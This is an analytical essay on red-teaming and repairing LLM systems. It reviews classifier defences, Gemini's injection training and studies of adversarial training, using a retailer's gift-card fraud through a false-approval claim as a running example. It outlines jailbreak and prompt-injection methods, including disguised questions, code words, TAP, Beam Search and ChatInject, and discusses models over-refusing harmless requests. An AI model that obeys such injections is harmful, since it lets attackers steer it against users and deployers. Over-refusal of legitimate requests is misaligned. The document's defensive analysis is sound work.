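Anthropic has published results for several generations of filters that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how the company builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model then generates examples of permitted and forbidden content. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on the result. One screens the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. When a red team finds a new kind of attack, staff can change the rules or the examples and retrain the classifiers.

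Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None reported a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because of an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged it.

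The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with a longer list of permitted content and different thresholds. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, the improved filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to under 5. They raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing required by 23.7 per cent. However, the human red team spent its thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

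*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack found in further testing of the first-generation classifiers. Attackers scattered a forbidden question through harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, or persuaded the model to answer in code words. The paper attributes this weakness to the output classifier, which never saw the question, so a disguised answer could look harmless. Anthropic replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the question and reply together, which took 50 per cent more computing than the old pair. Later versions reduced the computing needed by screening all traffic with a lightweight check and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier.

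Red teamers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the system answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Added computing cost, relative to last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
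| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Its vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the last generation's, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and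 the bounty terms partway through.

The production version refused 0.05 per cent of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073 per cent refused by the last-generation system in this comparison. Anthropic reports a larger drop in false refusals, 87 per cent, because it compares the production version with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. The clearest gain is that screening now needs little enough computation for Anthropic to apply it to all of a model's traffic.

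A successful attack may also be less useful to the attacker than the counts suggest. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of these disguises on graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get a worse answer. The gap between the two disguises suggests that another might reduce accuracy less. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort, although nobody in the programme had found one that answered all eight questions.

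### A repair under pressure

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a single finding led the company to go through the whole cycle in less than three weeks in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

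Anthropic reproduced the finding and ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak was minor. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although anyone with access to the weaker models could check the comparison. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for ranking jailbreaks: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could obtain them.

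Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. As with Phi-3, this figure measures success against the attack that prompted the repair. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were very strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't quantify the increase, so outsiders can't tell whether the repair did more good than harm. If the jailbreak really gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model, the benefit of blocking it was small.

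A provider that needs to fix a jailbreak quickly will usually block too much, because it hasn't yet learned how to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. In discussing Fable 5's safeguards on AI development, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

Developers can later reduce the number of harmless requests a safeguard blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. The company checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content,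 but it gives no attack success rate, so the change may have reduced resilience to jailbreaks.

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, since most people still get an answer. The retailer can similarly pass a suspicious conversation to staff. A customer who waits ten minutes for a refund is much better off than one the assistant turns away.

Premise 5 also covers risk that moves elsewhere. In September 2026 Scale AI sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive model, whose weights anyone can download, gave harmful, usable replies to 44 per cent of them, while the best two closed models did so for under 1 per cent. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a leading model protects no one by refusing to explain a common security tool, because the developer loses help and the attacker goes to a more permissive model. Similarly, a thief who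 can no longer get a gift card from the retailer's assistant may phone the call centre with the same story. If the call-centre staff can't check approvals either, a red team that tests only the chat window will report a success when the fraud has only moved to the phone.

### Repairs for a company that can't retrain the model

The retailer rents its model, so it can't do what Microsoft and Anthropic did. It can still repair the gift-card weakness in several ways, which vary widely in cost and reliability.

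The retailer can rewrite the system prompt to tell the assistant that an approval counts only if it appears in the order record. This takes an afternoon and will probably help. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested models that had to report a separate program's verdict despite injected text designed to make them report the opposite. Telling the models in the prompt that the verdict was authoritative and the other material untrusted cut the average attack success rate from 61 to 14 per cent. The rate fell from 28 to 1 per cent for Qwen, but it was still 26 per cent for gpt-oss, down from 91. These attacks were not designed to get around the new prompt.

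The task was very different from handling refunds, but even if the retailer achieved the same fourfold reduction, the gift-card attack would succeed about 7 per cent of the time instead of 30. A thief with 20 attempts would still have roughly a three in four chance of getting at least one card. Nakash and colleagues, who attacked customer-service agents with similar policies, also found that simple defences gave some protection but not enough.

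**Adding filters.** A filter could look for customers who claim a previous approval, but blocking them all would also turn away the honest ones. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found that several lightweight filters stopped straightforward attacks on open models, but long prompts full of reasoning consistently got past them.

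A filter works better when it checks for something definite. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from system prompts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Fixed rules in separate code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper promotes the company's own tools, but the result makes sense because code can search a reply for a known secret more easily than it can search a conversation for dishonesty. In the gift card case, the filter can check the address in the refund request.

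Changing the model can make an enormous difference, as Scale AI's results for cyber misuse show. It seems to matter less for refund fraud, where even the best model in *TACT-Bench* failed in more than a quarter of attacked conversations. A different model may also respond differently to the same system prompt, so the retailer has to rerun every regression test and probably look for new weaknesses.

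The retailer can narrow the refund function's permissions so that it pays only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. Like the £100 limit, this rule holds whatever the model outputs. The success rate for this attack falls to zero, provided the code works and adding a gift card to the account requires a separate check.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a more general version for retail agents. Before a tool runs, separate code checks the request against a snapshot of the shop's records and a log of earlier events. One rule checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. Text returned by a tool doesn't count as evidence, so a fake approval planted there has no effect on the check. When the code rejects a request, it returns the failed rules and a hint so the agent can try a permitted route instead of abandoning the customer.

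Such checks can also improve ordinary service. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a method for automatically turning written policies into checks, cites an experiment with a simulated airline. Four handwritten checks raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, completed correctly from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The checks helped because the agent had been breaking the airline's policy unnoticed.

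These checks are limited by what the records contain. If a customer falsely reports that a parcel never came, and the courier has no proof of delivery, the refund passes every check. A strict rule about where refunds can be sent will also block some honest customers, such as one whose old bank card has expired, and the retailer needs staff to handle these cases.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses before an agent uses a sensitive tool and continues only after approval. The retailer has to decide whose approval to require. In *LEANGUARD*, the customer confirms on a trusted screen outside the conversation. This works well against an indirect prompt injection, because an innocent customer would see an unfamiliar email address and decline. It does nothing against the gift-card thief, who will confirm. A member of staff has to approve that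 refund, and the approval screen should show the order record instead of the assistant's summary, which may repeat the thief's story.

Confirmation also takes time. If the assistant issues 500 refunds a day and each check takes two minutes, the checks take about 17 hours of staff time daily. Asking for approval only when the destination is new would reduce the checks to a few cases. The system in *Governance by Construction* can also be set to approve requests automatically, but a busy retailer that did this would lose the protection.

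The retailer can redesign the data flow to change which text can influence which tool. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A customer can't approve an exception to the refund policy, so a model that reads the customer's messages shouldn't be able to either. Under this design, staff record approvals in their own system, and the refund function reads them directly from there, not from the conversation.

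The same rule protects against attacks the red team hasn't tried on this function. A model that reads delivery notes written by couriers would have no access to refunds, so an instruction hidden in a note couldn't trigger one. However, the rule requires more engineering work and makes the assistant less flexible, since one model can no longer read everything and act on it.

**Reporting to the provider.** Only the provider can make the model itself less likely to accept invented approvals, which would help every company that uses it. But the retailer can't rely on a quick response. Fable 5's repair took less than three weeks because the government had forced the model offline. Under Anthropic's proposed criteria, which it designed for cyberattacks, the gift-card trick would rate as easy to use but score low for new capabilities and breadth. The retailer should send the provider a reproducible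 record and fix its own application in the meantime.

For this finding, the retailer should first restrict the refund function, because that stops the theft whether or not the model improves. It can reword the prompt the same day, mainly so that the assistant explains the rule to honest customers instead of promising a gift card that the function will block.

### Limiting damage or blocking attacks

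The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues for this order of priorities in general. Because prompt injection may never be fully preventable, David C, writing for the centre, wants designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can reach. Restrictions in ordinary code reduce the harm an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may be unsuitable for an LLM. Deep and colleagues reach a similar view from their experiments, arguing that application code should enforce security boundaries.

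Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It argues that trying is still worthwhile because good classifiers make a successful attack slow and expensive, further layers catch some of what gets through, and the company and its partners can use the time to find serious jailbreaks before criminals do. Red teamers needed 30 hours to find one high-risk vulnerability in its production classifiers, which gives this argument some support, although a well-funded attacker could certainly spend that long.

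Hardening a model can also help prevent harms that restricting its permissions can't. If a model explains how to make a chemical weapon, the explanation itself is harmful, so Anthropic can't prevent the harm by restricting which functions the model can call. Permissions tight enough to rule out all harmful actions also often leave an assistant unable to do much that is useful. When a provider makes its model harder to fool, deployers can let the model do more at the same level of risk.

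David C also recommends some hardening, such as marking outside text as data, because it makes attacks harder. He objects mainly to products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. The disagreement is about which approach a company should rely on when the two compete for money and time, and I think David C has the stronger argument for most business applications.

For an action such as a refund, a check in code is easier to test than a model's judgement, and it doesn't become less reliable when an attacker invents a more convincing story.

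Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't help when the harm is the text itself, as when a customer gets a retailer's assistant to write something abusive and posts a screenshot. The retailer then has to rely on the model, the system prompt and the filters, which can make such replies rarer but can't rule them out.

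## Whether repairs hold against attacks the red team did not find

The retailer's red team got a gift card by claiming that another agent had already approved it. Premise 3 holds only if the repair also stops other attacks, and that depends on what the retailer repairs.

The narrowest repair is a filter that recognises the tester's prompt. It would stop anyone who copied the wording, but not a thief who says that a supervisor approved the request by phone. A broader repair blocks the strategy by telling the assistant to disregard any approval missing from the order record, however the customer words the claim. The thief then has to try something else, such as pleading that the birthday is tomorrow. The retailer can also remove the underlying weakness by changing the refund function, which will send a gift card to any address. Once the function rejects unknown addresses, thieves cannot get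 a card sent to one, whatever they tell the assistant.

A restriction in code protects one action against every strategy, but it leaves the rest of the application exposed. If the assistant can change the email address on an account, a thief can claim that another agent approved the change, and then ask for a gift card that the rules allow. A model that had learned to reject claims of unrecorded approval would resist this strategy whatever action the thief requested, but it would still be vulnerable to strategies it had not learned to reject.

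Providers mostly repair the model itself, by training it on attacks paired with the replies it should have given (adversarial training). Most research on whether repairs generalise concerns this method, because nobody can inspect a trained model and tell which attacks it will now resist.

### Choosing held-out attacks

A model can pass a test on attacks it was trained on by memorising them, so the drop in harmful content that Microsoft measured for Phi-3 is weak evidence of how well the model resists new attacks. A fair test must use attacks held out of training, and these can differ from the training attacks in several ways.

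Suppose the retailer's red team has 200 successful conversations. The retailer writes its repair using 150 of them and keeps a random 50 for testing. If all 200 rely on a false approval, the 50 test only whether the repair works against new wording. The retailer has to set aside every conversation that uses a particular strategy, such as urgency, to test whether the repair works against a new one. Someone also has to attack the repaired assistant, revising the attack after each failure, to test how well the repair works against a determined attacker.

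The last kind of test often produces very different results. CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate against one model from 11 to 81 per cent, and a later section describes twelve published defences that adaptive attackers broke. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that prewritten templates failed completely against a large model trained to resist injection, while an attack that learned by trial and error succeeded in 21.88 per cent of cases.

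### Google's defence of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same repair against both static and adaptive attacks. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but few companies have published both kinds of results.

In their tests, an attacker plants text in an email or a calendar invitation. The aim is to make Gemini send the attacker something private from the conversation, such as the user's passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so one planted text has to work across hundreds of them. Google used three automated attacks:

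- **Actor-Critic** has one model write the text and another suggest improvements, based on how close the last version came to succeeding.
- **Beam Search** adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make success more likely.
- **TAP** (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) rewrites the text in ordinary language along several branches and drops the weakest.

Google ran these attacks on Gemini 2.0 and based many thousands more on the texts that succeeded. It paired the attacks with replies in which the model ignored the planted instruction and finished the user's task, then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool.

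The first test used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, aimed at five tools that the training had left out. The attack success rate fell from 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. Google then ran its attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best text each attack found, measured on conversations that the attack had not used.

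| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89 to 42 per cent, the 47-point reduction that Shi and colleagues report. But a real attacker would use whichever attack works best, and TAP still worked almost every time on the calendar. It also needed only half as many queries to find its best text as it had against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

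The training almost eliminated the attack that uses random tokens but was much less effective against attacks written in ordinary language. Random tokens probably look alike whatever the attacker wants, whereas a plausible sentence looks like the rest of the email. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model in general, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think this greater capability partly explains why the ordinary-language attacks weakened less.

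Adaptive attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. Google tested eight extra defences on Gemini 2.0, each against all three attacks. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed without the defence did better than attacks adapted to it. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback but were still easy to break. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

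One of these extra defences, a warning placed after the retrieved text that told the model not to reveal the user's private information, worked better than the training in the calendar scenario. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5. The warning forbids the harmful action however the attacker asks for it, so it comes closer to removing the weakness than training on examples does. But it would also hinder a user who wants to send their passport number to a hotel.

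The retailer could add a similar warning after each delivery note without retraining the model. The warning's position seems to matter, because a description of injection attacks placed before the retrieved text helped only slightly. The warning may be less effective when customers themselves try to persuade the model, since repeating the policy just before the attack made no difference in *TACT-Bench*.

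### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Google trained on thousands of attacks and still left a large gap, so it matters whether a red team should look for more attacks or for more kinds of attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two automated red teams for indirect prompt injection to examine this question.

The two red teams, RL-Hammer and PISmith, use reinforcement learning. An attacker model writes an injection, software runs the agent on a task that contains it, and the attacker model earns a reward if the agent follows the injection. Against a strong defence, nearly every attempt fails. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PISmith* that the attacker model then learns from a few lucky successes and soon writes little except injections like them. Their system encourages varied wording while successes are rare and gives each rare success more weight. The older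 RL-Hammer addresses the problem by training the attacker model against an undefended model as well as the defended one.

He and colleagues ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. By the usual measure, PISmith was a much better red team. It compromised 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

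The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen on each collection and tested them on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, which was not used in training. The three attacks they used were also new to the models. ChatInject is prewritten and imitates the markers that separate speakers in a conversation. TAP and a genetic search, which builds new attacks from earlier ones, each made up to about 250 attempts per task. The researchers scored each model on the most successful of the three attacks. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's was hijacked on 11.

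He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, imitation, in which the model copies the actions it would have taken without an attack. They also tested a third collection, from PIPETTE-Red, a red team they designed. Each cell below gives the number of test tasks hijacked (out of 40), then the number of ordinary tasks completed without an attack (out of 97). Before training, Qwen completed 60 ordinary tasks and Llama completed 39.

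| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 / 53 | 19 / 59 | 8 / 58 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 / 48 | 5 / 52 | 1 / 57 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 / 29 | 11 / 25 | 4 / 34 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 / 15 | 8 / 16 | 2 / 29 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but the evidence that it is worse is thin. Assuming the tasks are independent, the 20-point difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1 to 41 points. In the other three settings, the collections differ by only one or two tasks. Still, a collection two-thirds larger brought no visible benefit, which undermines the practice of judging a red team by how many attacks it finds.

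Reinforcement learning on either collection may not have helped Llama. Before any training, the genetic search hijacked Llama on 7 of the same 40 tasks. ChatInject hijacked it on 30 per cent of a larger set.

Some of the apparent successes arise because the agent has become less able to complete any task, including the attacker's. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama looks fairly secure, with 6 tasks hijacked, but it completed only 15 ordinary tasks, down from 39.

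### Measuring the variety of strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both red teams had found a few strategies and kept rewording them, which researchers call mode collapse. A reward for success doesn't encourage the attacker model to look for a second strategy once the first one works. PISmith encourages varied wording, but mostly while successes are rare. RL-Hammer tried rewarding attacks whose text differed, but the attacker model earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

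*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which an attacker rewarded only for success ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. These prompts worked on 98 per cent of attempts against the small Gemma model the attacker had practised on, but never against nine of ten other models. A defender who trained on those successes would have had thousands of examples of one attack.

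To check for mode collapse, He and colleagues used a measure that does not depend on wording. They had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the attacker's task as an item on the agent's own to-do list. Software then turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

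The next step, dictionary learning, looks for a small set of basic strategies from which all the descriptions can be approximately rebuilt. If the columns of X are the description vectors, the method chooses D and Γ to minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The 32 columns of D are the basic strategies, and Γ gives the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second term, weighted by the constant α, penalises explanations that use many strategies at once.

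The software can then compare a new attack with this dictionary. It picks out the strategies that best match the attack, and another language model rates how fully they explain it. The rating becomes a score between 0 and 1. A rewording of a known attack should score close to 1, and a new strategy close to 0.

He and colleagues built dictionaries from everything each red team had found at successive points in its run, and used them to explain ChatInject's attacks, which none of the red teams had seen. If a red team keeps discovering useful strategies, its later dictionaries should explain these attacks better. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen and 0.35 with Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted downwards after about the first fifth of the run, even though both collections of attacks kept growing.

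PIPETTE-Red uses the same score as part of its reward. On top of the usual reward for success, the attacker model earns

success × (1 − score)

where success is 1 or 0. Failed attacks earn nothing from this formula, so nonsense doesn't pay, and neither does a strategy that the dictionary already explains. The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a strategy that was new last time soon loses its bonus. PIPETTE-Red's final scores on ChatInject were about 0.60 with Qwen and 0.77 with Llama, and training on its attacks gave the fewest hijacked tasks in all four settings.

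This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks of the three, 8,299 against Qwen, so the variety and number of attacks rose together. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and He and colleagues say they have not established that low coverage is the only cause.

### Keeping ordinary tasks working

Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks with either standard method made both models worse at ordinary tasks, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. He and colleagues attribute this to crude feedback. Reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt, so an agent that ignored the injection but stopped too early scores zero, just like one that obeyed the attacker.

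Their own training method has the model check, before each action, whether the retrieved text contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. It also scores the model's output token by token. During training the developers know which text is the injection, so they can compute how likely each token would be if the model had been told to ignore that text, and how likely if it had been told to obey it. The method gives a bonus to tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection. With this method, Qwen completed 63 ordinary tasks and Llama 40, about the same as before any training.

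The researchers also tried the complete system on larger models. The genetic search hijacked the untrained Qwen3.6-27B on 28 of the 40 tasks and the trained version on 2. For GPT-OSS-20B, training reduced the number of hijacked tasks from 37 to 4. Under attack, the trained Qwen completed 36 of the users' tasks, compared with 39 before training.

SecOPD, a rival trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, is another case where prewritten attacks missed weaknesses. Such attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about 0.5 per cent of the time against both SecOPD and PIPETTE, so a company comparing the two on those results alone would have seen no difference. The genetic search, however, hijacked SecOPD on 12 of the 40 tasks.

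The 40 tasks are a stress test because He and colleagues picked ones on which simple attacks had already fooled the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore don't estimate how often an agent would be hijacked in general. A small model wrote the attacks without instructions tailored to PIPETTE and was limited to about 250 attempts, so a better-funded attacker might do considerably better.

### Varying the attacks while keeping their number fixed

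In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the effect of the variety of attack prompts from the effect of their number. They trained small models on 1,024 attack prompts from each of several automated red teams, then tested every trained model against every red team's prompts. The models had to refuse users' harmful requests.

The red teams differed in how strongly they encouraged varied attacks. REINFORCE rewards prompts only for succeeding. PPO + Novelty adds a reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. GFlowNet aims to sample many successful prompts instead of settling on the best. Active Attacks extends GFlowNet by periodically training the target to refuse every attack found so far, then starting again with a fresh attacker. Old attacks stop earning rewards, which pushes the new attacker to find different ones.

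The table gives the share of attack prompts that drew a harmful reply, averaged over four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Where the row and column match, the model had trained on that red team's attacks.

| Source of the 1,024 training prompts | Attacked by REINFORCE | Attacked by PPO + Novelty | Attacked by GFlowNet | Attacked by Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
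| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| PPO + Novelty | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Every trained model almost perfectly resisted the attacks it had trained on, so a team that tested only those attacks would have found all four training collections equally good. Against unfamiliar attacks, the models trained on narrower collections did much worse than the others, even though all the models were trained on the same number of prompts.

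The prompts in this study vary mainly in subject. GFlowNet's prompts against one model were repeatedly about how to find somebody's home address, while those from Active Attacks covered six of eleven categories of harm. Most are plain, undisguised questions, so the study is better evidence about covering different harms than about covering different ways of persuading a model. Active Attacks is also built on GFlowNet, so its good results against GFlowNet's prompts are partly results on similar attacks.

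Some of the "attacks" are requests that a model ought to answer. The published examples include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. A model that learns to refuse such questions will look more resilient but be less useful. Yun and colleagues found no loss on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure false refusals.

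Searching for diverse attacks is unreliable. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNets are prone to unstable training and to mode collapse, the problem they are meant to solve. A company that buys a tool advertised as finding diverse attacks still needs to check that the tool's attacks are varied.

### Repeated attack and retraining

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on jailbreaks that disguise the harmful request. An attacker model learned to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them, without examples of existing jailbreaks. Its reward multiplied a score for getting past the model by a score for how well the answer served the original request, so a harmless rewrite received almost no reward even if the model answered it.

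The researchers then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites, mixing in harmless requests at the last stage. They tested it on 200 harmful requests using five families of attack that were not used in the training: PAIR, which revises its prompt after each refusal; TAP; AutoDAN, a genetic search; PAP, which uses persuasion techniques; and translation into less common languages. They scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a convincing and specific harmful answer).

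The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2 per cent. Two more rounds of attack and retraining lowered it to 0.115, 76 per cent below the starting point. Gains shrank with each round, and the attacks that still got through produced poorer answers.

Another experiment by Markasserithodi and colleagues helps explain the result. They trained another copy of Llama in the same way, but only on attacks from PAIR. Its average score fell by 28.6 per cent, but this overstates the improvement on unfamiliar attacks because PAIR was also one of the five test families. On the four families that were new to both models, the average score fell by 51 per cent for the model trained on CHASE's attacks and by only 9 per cent for the model trained on PAIR's, which had learned very little beyond how to resist PAIR.

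CHASE also worked less well against some attacks. Attack scores for PAIR, the family that adapts to each refusal, fell by only 20 to 28 per cent in the first round. On one of the two sets of requests, translated attacks did slightly better after training than before. A collection of handwritten role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time.

The training also made the model less useful. After the first round, the model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, far fewer than any of the Phi-3 models. It answered 8 per cent of harmless requests set in games or stories. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

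Markasserithodi and colleagues regard the refusals as a reasonable tradeoff, since most known jailbreaks rely on fiction and role-play. But the refusals also show that the model learned to block a whole strategy, including wordings absent from its training, by refusing nearly everything that resembles it. This may be acceptable for a model that must never explain how to make a weapon, but an assistant that treated every customer with a story as a fraudster would be useless to the retailer.

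### Which repairs have generalised

Adversarial training reliably protects against new wordings of familiar attacks. It has also protected small models against unfamiliar attack methods, provided that the training attacks were varied. Results are mixed against attackers who adapt to the repaired model. They hijacked few tasks in PIPETTE, but in Google's calendar test the best attack remained almost as effective as before the repair. PIPETTE's more encouraging result came against attackers with about 250 queries per task, while Google's attackers had thousands to develop each text.

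Restrictions in code have the best record, within their narrow range. The fixed rules that Deep and colleagues tested let no secrets through, even against an adaptive attacker. A rule about where refunds can go should hold up equally well, but it can leave gaps, for example if the assistant can change the address that the rule relies on.

The retailer can't retrain its model, but its prompt rules and filters can be as narrow as any training set. It can test them by labelling each of the red team's successful conversations by strategy, then writing the repair without looking at the conversations for one strategy. If the repair stops attacks that rely on a false approval but those that rely on urgency succeed as often as before, it has blocked only one strategy. The labels also make the red team's report easier to judge, since thirty successful conversations that all depend on a false approval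 amount to one finding.

Someone who knows how the repair works should then spend a day or two trying to bypass it, and the tests should also include a set of legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. With 40 attempts before the repair and 40 after, the retailer can detect only large changes. A fall from 19 successful attacks to 11 could still be due to chance, as in the PIPETTE comparison.

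## Scope: which weaknesses the red team looks for

The scope of a red-team exercise is the range of weaknesses it could find. It depends on what the testers attack, what they count as success and what resources they have. The retailer's repairs so far have all concerned gift cards because those were the weaknesses its red team reported. If the retailer had hired a team to provoke offensive replies, that team might never have reported anything about refunds.

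### The dimensions of scope

A company can set the scope of an exercise along at least seven dimensions. The table compares two tests that the retailer might commission.

| Dimension | Test for offensive text | Test for unauthorised refunds |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | The model with its system prompt and filters | The whole application, including the refund function and order records |
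| Forbidden outcome | A reply that would embarrass the shop | A payment that the refund policy doesn't allow |
| Attacker | A prankster who wants a screenshot | A thief with a customer account, or an outsider who writes text the assistant will read |
| Entry points | The chat window | The chat window, delivery notes, account settings |
| Languages and media | Insults and slang in every language the shop serves | Any language the model understands, plus photos of damaged goods |
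| Conversation | Often a single message | Several messages, sometimes over several days |
| Testers' access | Whatever a visitor to the website sees | Test accounts with orders, the written policy, logs of tool requests |

The two reports would have little in common. The team looking for offensive text might find that the assistant writes a crude limerick about a rival shop when a customer asks for a birthday verse. The refund team might find the invented approval, a courier's note that triggers a payment, and an order number that works for the wrong customer. A judge that looks for abuse would pass every reply in a conversation with a polite thief, and a check of the payment records would not reveal the limerick.

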